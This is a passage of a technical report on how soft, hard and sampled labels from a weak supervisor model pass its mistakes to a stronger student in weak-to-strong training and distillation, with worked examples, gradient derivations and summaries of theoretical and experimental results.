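# Soft and hard weak labels, and how much of a supervisor's errors each passes on

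## The choice of label when a weak model teaches a strong one

Weak-to-strong training is a machine learning method in which a smaller, less capable model (the supervisor) produces the labels from which a larger, more capable model (the student) learns a task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study a problem that nobody can yet test directly. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of their supervision will be wrong. The small model stands in for the fallible human, so researchers can count how many of its mistakes the large model repeats.

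The supervisor assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. A soft label keeps all of these probabilities, a hard label keeps only the most probable answer, and a sampled label is one answer drawn at random according to the probabilities. The evidence is mixed on whether soft labels pass on more of the supervisor's behaviour, including its mistakes. A common and plausible view is that they do, because they contain more information about the supervisor. Some of the confusion comes from papers that use the same words for different things.

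### The weak-to-strong set-up

For text classification, Burns and colleagues start by splitting a dataset in half. The rest goes as follows:

1. The small model trains on the first half with ground-truth labels, meaning the correct answers. It is now the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels the second half, which it has never seen.
3. The large model trains on the second half with the supervisor's labels. It never sees the correct answers.
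4. Another copy of the large model trains on ground truth. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when its labels contain no mistakes.

A separate test set, with correct answers, gives a score for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model.

The split matters because a model can memorise its training answers. If the supervisor labelled its own training questions, the labels would contain too few mistakes and be too confident. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, also uses the supervisor's labels on a separate batch of questions to decide when to stop training the student. Using correct answers for this would give the student help that a real weak supervisor could not provide.

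### One question, three labels

Suppose the question is "Is a whale a fish?" and the supervisor gives 0.6 to "yes", which is wrong, and 0.4 to "no". Suppose the supervisor must also choose which of four planets, Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, has the hottest surface. It prefers Mercury, but the correct answer is Venus.

| Format | Two-answer question | Four-answer question |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | yes 0.6, no 0.4 | Mercury 0.45, Venus 0.35, Mars 0.15, Earth 0.05 |
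| Hard | yes 1, no 0 | Mercury 1, all others 0 |
| Sampled | "yes" in 60% of draws, "no" in 40% | "Mercury" in 45% of draws, "Venus" in 35%, "Mars" in 15%, "Earth" in 5% |

On the whale question, the hard label omits how uncertain the supervisor was. It would be the same if the supervisor had given "yes" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The label therefore loses the margin, which in a two-answer task is the distance of the supervisor's probability from 1/2, here 0.1.

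A hard label discards more information when there are four possible answers. The soft label shows that the model considered Venus almost as likely as its top answer and Earth very unlikely, while the hard label records only the top answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that such rankings among the less likely answers carry much of what a model has learned. Their example was a picture of a BMW, which a good model might very occasionally mistake for a garbage truck but far more rarely for a carrot.

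A single sampled label contains none of it either, although many draws on similar questions would recover the proportions. Sampling also changes which labels are wrong. The hard label on the whale question is always wrong, while the sampled label is right in 40% of draws. On the planet question, sampling sometimes produces "Mars", a mistake that never appears in the hard label.

### Cross-entropy, temperature and calibration

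Training needs a number that measures how far the student's probabilities are from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If the label gives probability y to each answer k, and the student gives q, the loss on that question is

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,q) = -\sum_k y_k \log q_k .$$

A student that gives 0.3 to "yes" and 0.7 to "no" on the whale question has the right answer. With the hard label, its loss is −log 0.3, about 1.20. With the soft label, it is −(0.6 log 0.3 + 0.4 log 0.7), about 0.87. Both labels penalise the student for disagreeing, but the hard one penalises it more. With a sampled label, the loss is 1.20 in 60% of draws and 0.36 in the other 40%. This also averages to 0.87, because the sampled loss is an unbiased estimate of the soft one. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) notes this, and adds that with finite data and a student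 of limited capacity the two can still produce different models.

Cross-entropy equals another common loss, the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from supervisor to student, plus a term that depends only on the label. Training the student to minimise one therefore minimises the other.

Temperature is a setting that makes a distribution flatter or sharper. A classifier first computes a raw score z (a logit) for each answer and then turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues divide each score by a temperature T before that step:

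$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} .$$

At T = 1 the whale label stays at 0.6. At T = 2 it softens to about 0.55, and at T = 0.1 it hardens to about 0.98, nearly a hard label. The top answer is "yes" at every temperature, so changing the temperature can make a mistaken label more or less confident but cannot correct it. When a language model generates text at temperature 0, it always picks its most probable option, which produces a hard label. Burns and colleagues produced their labels for chess puzzles this way.

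Hinton and colleagues train the student at the same high temperature they use to soften the teacher's labels, then set it back to 1 afterwards. A student that matched the labels perfectly would therefore end up with the teacher's original confidence. If the temperature applies only to the labels, a student that matches them perfectly ends up with the softened probabilities instead.

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Among all the questions to which a calibrated supervisor gives 0.6 for its top answer, that answer is right 60% of the time. The whale question on its own is therefore no evidence of bad calibration, since a calibrated supervisor should be wrong on four in ten such questions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure the departure from calibration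 with

$$\mathrm{MCE}(f) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_x \left| f_i(x) - P\left(y_i = 1 \mid f_i(x)\right) \right| ,$$

where f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the model's probability for answer i and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that answer is correct. The measure runs from 0 (calibrated) to 2. They also prove that the student's calibration error must stay close to the supervisor's when the student imitates it closely. The guarantee is fairly loose: an average KL divergence of only 0.01 between them still allows the two errors to differ by about 0.2.

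Calibration also lets us calculate how much accuracy sampling loses. If a calibrated supervisor assigns a probability of 0.8 to its top answer on every two-answer question, its hard labels are right 80% of the time. A sampled label is right if the draw picks the top answer and that answer is correct (0.8 × 0.8), or if it picks the other answer and the top one is wrong (0.2 × 0.2). Sampled labels are therefore right 68% of the time. However, the extra mistakes are random, and a student may be much less likely to learn random mistakes than systematic ones.

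### Two measures of what the student inherits

Burns and colleagues summarise an experiment with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}} .$$

In one image-classification experiment, the supervisor, an old network called AlexNet, scored 56.6%. A much stronger vision model scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 41.5%. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

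PGR can mislead because it depends on the ceiling as well as on the student's accuracy. A different student model trained on the same AlexNet labels reached only 60.7% accuracy. But its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was about 58%, higher than that of the more accurate student.

PGR is still in use. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports experiments at Anthropic in which a model with half a billion parameters supervises one with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a task of judging which chat reply people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97.

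PGR measures accuracy, though, which shows only indirectly whether a student has copied its supervisor's mistakes. Error agreement measures this more directly, as the share of the supervisor's mistakes on which the student gives the same wrong answer. An override is a case where the supervisor is wrong and the student is right. In a two-answer task, the student either repeats each of the supervisor's mistakes or overrides it. With four answers, the student can also give a different wrong answer, such as "Mars" where the supervisor answered "Mercury".

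Two students can have the same PGR but inherit different numbers of the supervisor's mistakes. In a made-up test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor gets 700 right and the ceiling is 900. One student corrects 150 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes but gets 50 questions wrong that the supervisor got right. Another corrects 100 and adds no new mistakes. Both get 800 right, for a PGR of 50%, but error agreement is 50% for the first and 67% for the second. Someone who cares mainly about inherited mistakes would prefer the first student but couldn't identify it from PGR alone.

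### Where the supervisor is wrong, and how confidently

The supervisor's error function describes which inputs the supervisor gets wrong and how confident it is in each wrong answer. The two can vary separately, and soft and hard labels treat them differently.

Suppose two supervisors give the same wrong answers to 300 questions and agree on everything else. The first assigns its wrong answers a probability of 0.55, and the second assigns them 0.95. Their hard labels are identical, so a student trained on hard labels would get the same training data from either one. With soft labels, the first supervisor's errors are marked as close to guesses, while the second's are almost as firm as hard labels. The choice between soft and hard labels therefore matters less when a supervisor is confident about everything. *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (2019)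 reports such a case, in which the predictions of the language model BERT were so confident that they were almost hard labels already.

Even at the same level of confidence, how much of a supervisor's error the student picks up depends on which questions the supervisor misses. If the supervisor fails on every question that contains a negation, the student can learn that pattern as a rule, whereas random errors give it no pattern to learn. This is why Burns and colleagues found, in synthetic tests with hard labels, that students improved far more when the supervisor's errors were random than when the students could easily simulate them.

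Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the same point mathematically for students that are linear in their training labels and minimise squared error. Such a student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In their two-dimensional example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error depends only on where the larger part of the supervisors' error falls. It is 3 if that part is outside what the student can represent and 6 if it is inside. Real neural networks are not linear in this sense, so the numbers do not carry over to them. But the example shows that a supervisor should not be judged by its accuracy alone, whichever label format it uses.

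### Two meanings of "hard label"

Most experiments that compare soft and hard labels come from knowledge distillation, where a teacher model trains a student model that is usually smaller. In many of these papers, a hard label is the correct answer from the dataset. Hinton and colleagues use the term this way, and so does *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026), which studies models that classify particle-collision data. Its distilled students train on a mixture of two losses, with weight 0.7 on the teacher's softened probabilities and 0.3 on the true class. The comparison students train on the true class alone.

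That experiment measures whether a teacher's probabilities help when added to the correct answers, which a weak-to-strong student doesn't have. Ground-truth labels also cannot pass on a supervisor's mistakes, because the supervisor didn't produce them. So when "hard labels" means ground-truth labels, soft labels will almost inevitably transfer more of a teacher's quirks than hard labels do.

Other papers do use "hard" for the teacher's own top answer, as in the whale example. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) treats the teacher's highest-scoring class as the true label. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical study of weak-to-strong training, keeps only the sign of the supervisor's output, which is the same as keeping its top answer when a task has two possible answers.

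Work on language models uses "hard" in another way. Wang and colleagues call a token (a word or piece of a word) a hard label when it is drawn at random from the teacher's distribution, which is a sampled label in this report's terms. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses "hard distillation" for training on text that the teacher has generated.

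The difference in vocabulary can make results look more contradictory than they are. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, found that soft labels let a student recover facts that its teacher had memorised and the student had never seen, while training on the data's own class labels did not. Borkar and colleagues found that hard distillation passed on 2.7 times as many examples memorised specifically by the teacher as soft distillation did. The first comparison is between the teacher's probabilities and labels that don't come from the teacher. In the second, both students learn from the teacher, so it is closer to the choice in a weak-to-strong experiment, although memorised text is not the same as a wrong answer.

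A student that copies its supervisor's labels exactly makes the same mistakes whether the labels are soft or hard. On the whale question, the soft label gives "yes" 0.6 and the hard label gives it 1, so a student that reproduces either one wrongly answers "yes". The number of mistakes passed on can differ between the two formats only if students copy imperfectly, whether because they saw too little data, stopped training early or could not represent the pattern in the supervisor's errors.

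## What each label format asks the student to copy

Training changes the student's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the student's outputs change, so it determines what effect a label has. Cross-entropy has a simple gradient, and most of the differences between soft, hard and sampled labels follow from it.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

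Take a question with two possible answers. Let q be the student's probability for "yes" and s its log-odds, the logarithm of q/(1 − q). Then q = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), and q changes with s at the rate q(1 − q). If the label gives "yes" a probability of y, the loss is −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q), and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{CE}}{ds} = \left(-\frac{y}{q} + \frac{1-y}{1-q}\right) q(1-q) = q - y .$$

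The gradient is the student's probability minus the label's. Training moves the log-odds the opposite way, so the student's probability moves toward the label's. With more than two answers, the same rule holds for each raw score, so the gradient for answer k is q<sub>k</sub> − y<sub>k</sub>. Hinton and colleagues derive this form with an extra factor of 1/T when teacher and student both use temperature T.

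On the question "Is a whale a fish?", the supervisor wrongly gave "yes" a probability of 0.6. The gradient for "yes" depends on the label format and the probability the student currently gives "yes". A negative gradient means training makes "yes" more likely.

| Label | Target for "yes" | Student at 0.3 | Student at 0.6 | Student at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Hard | 1 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
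| Ground truth | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

A student that starts by giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.3 has the right answer, but both of the supervisor's labels raise that probability. The soft label raises it only to 0.6 and lowers it if it goes higher, while the hard label keeps raising it towards 1. The soft and hard gradients always differ by 0.4, the probability that the supervisor gave to its second answer. If the supervisor had been 99% sure, they would differ by only 0.01, so the format matters little when a supervisor is confident.

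A real network cannot adjust its answers one at a time, because each weight affects many of them. The gradient for a weight is a sum over all the training questions, where each question contributes (q − y) times the weight's effect on that question's log-odds. The student can settle at a point where these contributions cancel out even though q differs from y on most questions.

### What a perfect fit would copy

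If the student can fit every question separately and trains until the loss can fall no further, every gradient will be zero, or as close to zero as it can get, so q will match y on every question.

With soft labels, this student learns to give the same probabilities as the supervisor on every question, including those the supervisor gets wrong. On the whale question, for example, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. Because the probabilities match, the student is calibrated if the supervisor was.

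With hard labels, the target is a probability of 1, which no finite log-odds can reach. The log-odds therefore keep growing for as long as training continues, and the loss approaches zero. The student gives the supervisor's answer to every question, so it makes the same mistakes. If the supervisor was right 80% of the time, the student is also right 80% of the time, but its confidence in every answer is nearly 100%.

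With sampled labels, the result depends on the number of draws. A student that repeatedly sees the same single draw for each question can memorise the draws, including those that differ from the supervisor's top answer. If each pass through the data uses new draws, the student can only match their proportions, which gives the same result as training on soft labels.

Soft and hard labels can pass on different mistakes only when the student fits them incompletely, because the supervisor's confidence in a mistake can then affect whether the student copies it.

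A stronger student often fits the labels no more completely than a weaker one, even though it can represent more functions. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain why in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their example, the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that sees only which words occur can put large weights on those two words and match every label, including the mistakes. A student that builds on the representations of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model, ends up more accurate than the rule.

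Their theory assumes that most wrongly labelled texts have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. Such a student can reproduce a wrong label only by contradicting many correct ones, which raises its training loss. The supervisor in this theory either gives a single answer or abstains, so the result concerns hard labels. It does not show whether adding the supervisor's probabilities would make its mistakes easier or harder to fit.

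### Sampled labels and noise

The label enters the gradient q − y only through y, so averaging over labels averages the gradient. If the supervisor's probability for "yes" is p, a sampled label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the expected gradient is

$$p\,(q-1) + (1-p)\,q = q - p ,$$

which is the gradient for the soft label. On the whale question, a student at 0.3 gets a gradient of −0.7 in 60% of draws and +0.3 in 40%, and these average to −0.3.

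The individual draws are noisy, though, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), about 0.49 here, which is larger than the average gradient. Averaging 100 independent draws reduces the noise to about 0.05. Hinton and colleagues cite this difference in noise as a reason a student can often learn from soft labels with less data and a higher learning rate.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, tested the equivalence on language models, where each possible next token counts as an answer. They used a teacher with 3 billion parameters to train a student with 300 million. They built each label from several random draws, which covered 12 different tokens on average, and compared the resulting gradient with the one from the teacher's full distribution. The two gradients had the same length, and the angle between them was 4°. When they kept the 12 most probable tokens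 instead, the angle was 58°.

The trained students also had very similar final losses. The loss was 2.75 with either the full distribution or about 12 sampled tokens, and 2.77 with an average of 2.4 sampled tokens. A student trained on the actual text alone reached 2.81.

This student trained on 10 billion tokens, so the noise had many chances to average out. It has far fewer in a weak-to-strong experiment with a few thousand questions and one draw for each. The equivalence also holds only on average over draws. If the experimenter draws the labels once and reuses them on every pass, the student gets the same accidental errors each time and may learn them.

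### Temperature as a scale from soft to hard

If v is the supervisor's log-odds for "yes", the label at temperature T is

$$y_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v/T}} .$$

At T = 1 this is the ordinary soft label. It approaches the hard label as T falls towards zero. As T rises, it approaches 1/2 for every question, at which point it contains no information.

A student that fits these labels perfectly has log-odds of v/T, so it gives the same answers as the supervisor and differs only in confidence. Soft and hard labels are thus two settings of the temperature, and a researcher who tunes it can end up anywhere between them.

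The high end of the scale works differently if the student uses the same temperature as the teacher during training, as in the method of Hinton and colleagues. They show that with N possible answers and a high temperature, the gradient is approximately

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}\,(z_i - v_i) ,$$

where z<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>i</sub> are the student's and teacher's raw scores for answer i, shifted so that each set averages zero. This is the gradient of a squared error between the scores. The student now has to copy the score of every answer equally closely, even answers that the teacher considers almost impossible.

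Those very low scores may be useful, but they may also be mostly noise, since the teacher's training hardly constrained them. In experiments with handwritten digits, a very small student with 30 units per layer learned best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. Students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. The gradient in the formula also shrinks with the square of the temperature, so Hinton and colleagues multiply it by T² when they combine this loss with another one.

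### What the lower-ranked answers add

When there are more than two possible answers, the supervisor's ranking of the ones it didn't choose also affects the gradient from a soft label. On the question about the hottest planet, the supervisor gave Mercury 0.45, Venus 0.35, Mars 0.15 and Earth 0.05. Suppose an untrained student gives each planet 0.25. The hard label makes Mercury more likely and the other three less likely, including Venus, the correct answer. The soft label makes both Mercury and Venus more likely.

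A student that fits the soft label perfectly still answers "Mercury". But if its own knowledge points to Venus, the soft label pushes it away from that answer less strongly than the hard label does. The soft label can also rank the less likely answers wrongly. This supervisor gives Mars a higher probability than Earth, although Earth is hotter.

Hinton and colleagues found that a teacher's lower-ranked probabilities can teach a student about a class it has never seen. They removed every picture of a 3 from a student's training data, so it could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. The student missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because the single number setting its overall tendency to answer "3" was far too low. After the researchers corrected that number, the student missed only 14.

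These probabilities are often tiny. The teacher might give one picture of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and another picture the reverse. At a temperature of 1, differences this small have almost no effect on the gradient. Raising the temperature makes them large enough for the student to learn from.

Language models have such large vocabularies that researchers often store only the teacher's k most probable tokens, which lets them measure how much the lower ranks matter. If k is 1, the label is hard. Anshumann and colleagues found that their student needed a large k. With the top 12 tokens, its loss was 2.87, worse than the 2.81 it reached with no teacher. With the top 300, it was 2.76, close to the 2.75 from the full distribution. Students that learned from only a few tokens were also overconfident, since their labels gave every other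 token a probability of zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise reports that keeping only the top 128 tokens raised the loss by 0.11 compared with the full distribution.

A common fix is to rescale both the teacher's and the student's probabilities so that the kept tokens add up to 1. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that this loss has no gradient on the total probability of the dropped tokens. In the planets example, if the label keeps only Mercury and Venus, rescaling turns their probabilities from 0.45 and 0.35 into 0.56 and 0.44. A student that gives Mercury 0.09 and Venus 0.07 has the same rescaled values, so its loss is zero, even though it gives Mars and Earth a combined 0.84.

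In an experiment with k = 256, the teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to dropped tokens. A student trained on the rescaled labels gave them 7.8%, and one trained on the full distribution gave them 4.7%. Adding an ordinary loss on real text shrank the gap about fourfold, and the overall effect on performance was smaller than the effect of choosing a different teacher and student.

Most of these experiments used teachers larger than their students and measured how well the student predicts text. They show that the lower ranks can contain a lot of useful information when there are tens of thousands of possible answers. They are not evidence about two-answer tasks, which have no lower ranks to lose, and they don't measure whether the student picks up the teacher's mistakes.

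### Self-training, where the student starts as the supervisor

In self-training, a model labels some data and then trains on its own labels, called pseudo-labels. Self-training isolates the effect of the label format because the student and the supervisor begin as the same model.

If the pseudo-labels are soft, each label y equals the model's own probability q, so the gradient is zero on every question. The model is already at the minimum of its loss, and training doesn't change it. With hard pseudo-labels, the gradient is zero only where the model was already certain. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the gradient is −0.4, and training pushes that probability towards 1. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes hard labelling as a small modification of the loss function, but here the model learns only if the labels are hard.

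Training on hard pseudo-labels doesn't necessarily change any of a model's answers. Each label pushes the model further towards the answer it already gives to that question. An answer can flip only because questions share weights, so the labels on other questions can outweigh its own. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) point out in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that a linear model can fit its own hard labels almost perfectly by multiplying all its weights by a large number, which leaves every answer the same. Training therefore needs some restriction on the weights, such as a limit on their size.

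Kumar and colleagues wanted to keep a classifier accurate as its inputs slowly change. In one of their datasets, the classifier sorts American high school portraits by gender. A model trained on labelled photos from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but only 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Their method works through the years in between. At each step, the current model gives hard labels to the next batch of unlabelled photos, and a new model trains on those labels with some restriction on its weights.

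Their main theorem covers one such step for linear classifiers. It assumes that some linear classifier does well on each batch, that the proportion of each class stays fixed, and that no input moves further between batches than the margin the classifier tries to keep around its decision boundary. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L(\theta', Q) \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta, P) + \alpha^* + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

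Here θ is the old model on the old batch P, and θ′ is the new model on the new batch Q. The loss L is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for one that is right by a comfortable margin, and in between for one that is only just right. The inputs move by at most ρ, the weights have size at most R, and the margin is 1/R. α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could get on the new batch, B bounds the typical size of the inputs, and n is the number of unlabelled examples.

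The theorem's bound multiplies the old loss by at least 2, so it limits how much worse the model can get at each step but doesn't guarantee improvement. Over many steps the bound grows exponentially, and Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the actual loss does too. They also show that self-training can double the model's loss even when the inputs don't change. Under stronger assumptions, self-training ends at the best possible classifier if each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, the shifts are small, the unlabelled data is unlimited and the first model is close to the best possible one.

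Their experiments compared the two formats directly:

| Accuracy after gradual self-training | Synthetic Gaussian data | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 99.3% | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| Soft labels | 90.5% | 44.1% | 80.1% |
| Hard labels, no explicit restriction on the weights | 84.6% | 45.8% | 76.5% |

Hard labels outperformed soft labels on all three datasets, by a wide margin on the rotating digits and a narrow one on the portraits. Soft labels still did somewhat better than no self-training, although by the zero-gradient argument they should have had no effect. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training itself may mildly restrict the weights.

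This case against soft labels depends on the student starting out identical to its supervisor. A stronger student starts with different probabilities, so soft labels give it a gradient wherever the two disagree. But that gradient pulls the student towards the supervisor's function, including its mistakes, and disappears when the two match.

### Retraining on hard labels to remove random noise

Self-training can also help a model recover from errors in its original training labels. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-class problem in which each correct label is flipped with probability p, independently of the input. A model trains on these noisy labels, predicts a hard label for each training example, and trains again on its predictions.

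Retraining works because a flipped label deep inside one class is surrounded mostly by correctly labeled examples. The first model usually predicts the majority label there, so its predictions can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. In one simulation with 300 examples and 40% of the labels flipped, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. When the researchers moved the two classes closer together, retraining left accuracy at 68%.

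The proof concerns a simple linear classifier that adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. It assumes a straight boundary separates the two classes with a gap between them. Let d be the number of input features and m = d/(1 − 2p)², which grows as the labels get noisier. Ignoring constants and the size of the gap, retraining improves accuracy if p is close enough to 1/2 and the number of training examples is between m log m and dm. With too few examples, the first model is no better than the noisy labels. Das and colleagues think the upper limit may come from their method of proof and not from retraining itself.

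They also tested retraining on real datasets after adding noise to the labels, as companies sometimes do to protect users' privacy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, only 33% of the labels were correct in the noisiest version. A network trained on those labels reached 57.8% test accuracy, and retraining it on its own hard labels raised this to 60.1%. Retraining it only on examples where its prediction agreed with the noisy label gave 63.8%. On a dataset of news articles, the three accuracies were 69.2%, 75.6% and 81.0%.

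None of this shows that hard labels are better than soft ones, because the theorem compares retraining with the first round of training and not with soft retraining. A follow-up by Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derives the best possible training target when the model's prediction and the noisy label are both available, and it turns out to be soft. For two equally common classes, the best estimate of the log-odds of the positive class is

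$$\ell = c\,u + \hat{y}\,\log\frac{1-p}{p} ,$$

where u is the model's raw prediction, ŷ is the noisy label (+1 or −1), and c is a number that depends on how reliable the model is. The target is 2/(1 + e<sup>−ℓ</sup>) − 1, which runs smoothly from −1 to 1. When p is 0.4, the noisy label shifts the log-odds by only 0.41, while at p = 0.1 it shifts them by 2.2. A hard label ignores both the strength of the prediction and the noisy label. The derivation assumes that the data come from a known statistical model and that the retraining procedure includes special correction terms, but a simplified version also beat earlier retraining methods in practice when the labels were very noisy.

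Both results depend on random errors. Das and colleagues list uniform noise as a limitation of their theory, and it is a serious one for weak-to-strong training. As Lang and colleagues emphasise, the input determines a weak model's label, so its errors are not random. Where those errors follow a pattern, a student may find no correct majority among the labels of similar inputs.

### When the temperature is tuned

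*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) compares soft and hard pseudo-labels more evenly. The data form two overlapping Gaussian clouds with randomly flipped labels, and a linear classifier learns from its own predictions. Takanami et al. optimise the temperature of the pseudo-labels, along with the penalties on large weights in both rounds of training. Hard labels are the limit at one end of the temperature range, so the best soft label can never do worse than the hard one, though how much better it does remains an open question.

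Takanami and colleagues found that soft labels do only slightly better than hard labels. With no label noise, any gain must come from the extra information in soft predictions, and error improved by less than 0.4% in a version of the model with squared-error loss. With noisy labels and plenty of data, hard labels gave nearly all of the improvement that soft labels did. Soft labels had a clearer advantage when data were scarce or the noise was low, but the total gain in those cases was small. Takanami and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of self-distillation in this setting comes from correcting wrong labels, for which the top answer is usually enough.

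They checked this on photos of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped, training only the last layer of a pretrained network. Self-distillation improved performance by about 5% with a medium amount of data and by almost nothing with a lot of data. Hard labels again helped substantially, and soft labels added more to that benefit as the dataset shrank.

Kumar and colleagues reported a large advantage for hard labels on rotating digits, which seems to conflict with this result, but their soft labels were the model's own unmodified probabilities, which produce no gradient. Takanami and colleagues tuned the temperature and the weight penalties, so their soft labels did produce one. Together, these results suggest that untuned soft labels are a poor choice for self-training, and that partly hardening them may work about as well as hardening them completely.

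Takanami and colleagues used the same linear model as teacher and student and derived their formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that does not yet amount to a rigorous proof here. Such a model cannot represent some of the ways a stronger student differs from its supervisor. The student may have features that the supervisor lacks, and it may answer some questions correctly before training. The small benefit from soft labels in a linear two-class problem is also weak evidence about tasks with many classes, where the lower-ranked answers contain more information.

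### Soft labels and small students

Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, study a student that differs from its teacher. They ask why a small network often learns better from a large network's probabilities than from hard labels, which in their paper are the correct answers in the dataset. Their student has one hidden layer, and their theoretical teacher is an infinitely wide version of the same kind of network.

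The number of hidden neurons that is enough to bring the student's average classification error during training below ε depends on γ, the margin by which the teacher's features separate the two classes. This margin is small when the task is hard. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about 1/(γ²ε) neurons are enough with soft labels and about 1/γ⁴ with hard labels. If γ and ε are both 0.01, that is one million neurons with soft labels and one hundred million with hard labels. Both figures are upper limits on the number needed, so they compare what has been proven sufficient, not what a student actually needs.

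Experiments with very small networks support the same conclusion. The students had to tell whether a handwritten digit was greater than 4. A student with four hidden neurons reached 95.6% accuracy with soft labels and 88.8% with hard labels. With eight neurons, the accuracies were much closer, at 96.6% and 95.8%. After the researchers removed the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, which are easy to confuse, the four-neuron student reached 95.8% with soft labels and 93.0% with hard labels.

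The explanation again depends on the gradient. A soft label sets a finite target for the log-odds, so the student's weights can stay close to their starting values, where a wide enough network already has useful features. A hard label sets an infinite target, so training keeps pushing the log-odds upwards, which moves the weights further and can disturb those features. This argument should also apply to a teacher's top answer, which sets the same infinite target. In the theorem, the two meanings of "hard label" coincide because Mandal and colleagues define the teacher to be right on every training example.

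The theorem cannot show which format passes on more mistakes, because its teacher makes none on the training data. It also concerns students with barely enough neurons for the task, while a weak-to-strong student is larger than its supervisor. If soft labels are easier to fit even when they are wrong, they could also make it easier for a student to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

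## How the supervisor's confidence in a mistake affects the student

A soft wrong label pushes the student toward the error less than a hard one does, especially if the supervisor had low confidence in it. Whether the student's answer changes also depends on the student's confidence in the right answer before training. A simple model of a single question combines the strength of the push with the student's initial confidence.

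### When the student keeps the right answer

Take a two-answer question that the supervisor gets wrong. Let p be the probability it gives to the right answer, so p is below 1/2 and the margin is m = 1/2 − p. Let z be the student's log-odds for the right answer, which start at a positive value z<sub>0</sub>, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) be the matching probability. The student's earlier training and its other questions make it hard to change this one answer. The model represents that difficulty as a quadratic penalty of strength k for moving away from z<sub>0</sub>:

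$$L(z) = -p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(z)) + \frac{k}{2}(z-z_0)^2 .$$

The cross-entropy part has the gradient derived earlier, the student's probability minus the label's, so

$$L'(z) = \sigma(z) - p + k(z-z_0) .$$

This expression always increases with z, so the loss has exactly one minimum. The student ends up with the right answer if that minimum is at a positive z, which happens when the slope at z = 0 is negative. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the condition is 1/2 − p − kz<sub>0</sub> < 0, or

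$$m < k z_0 .$$

The student overrides the mistake when the supervisor's margin is smaller than k times the student's starting log-odds. A hard label sets p to 0, so its margin is always 1/2. Hardening the labels therefore makes a mistake the supervisor made with 51% confidence as difficult to override as one it made with 99% confidence.

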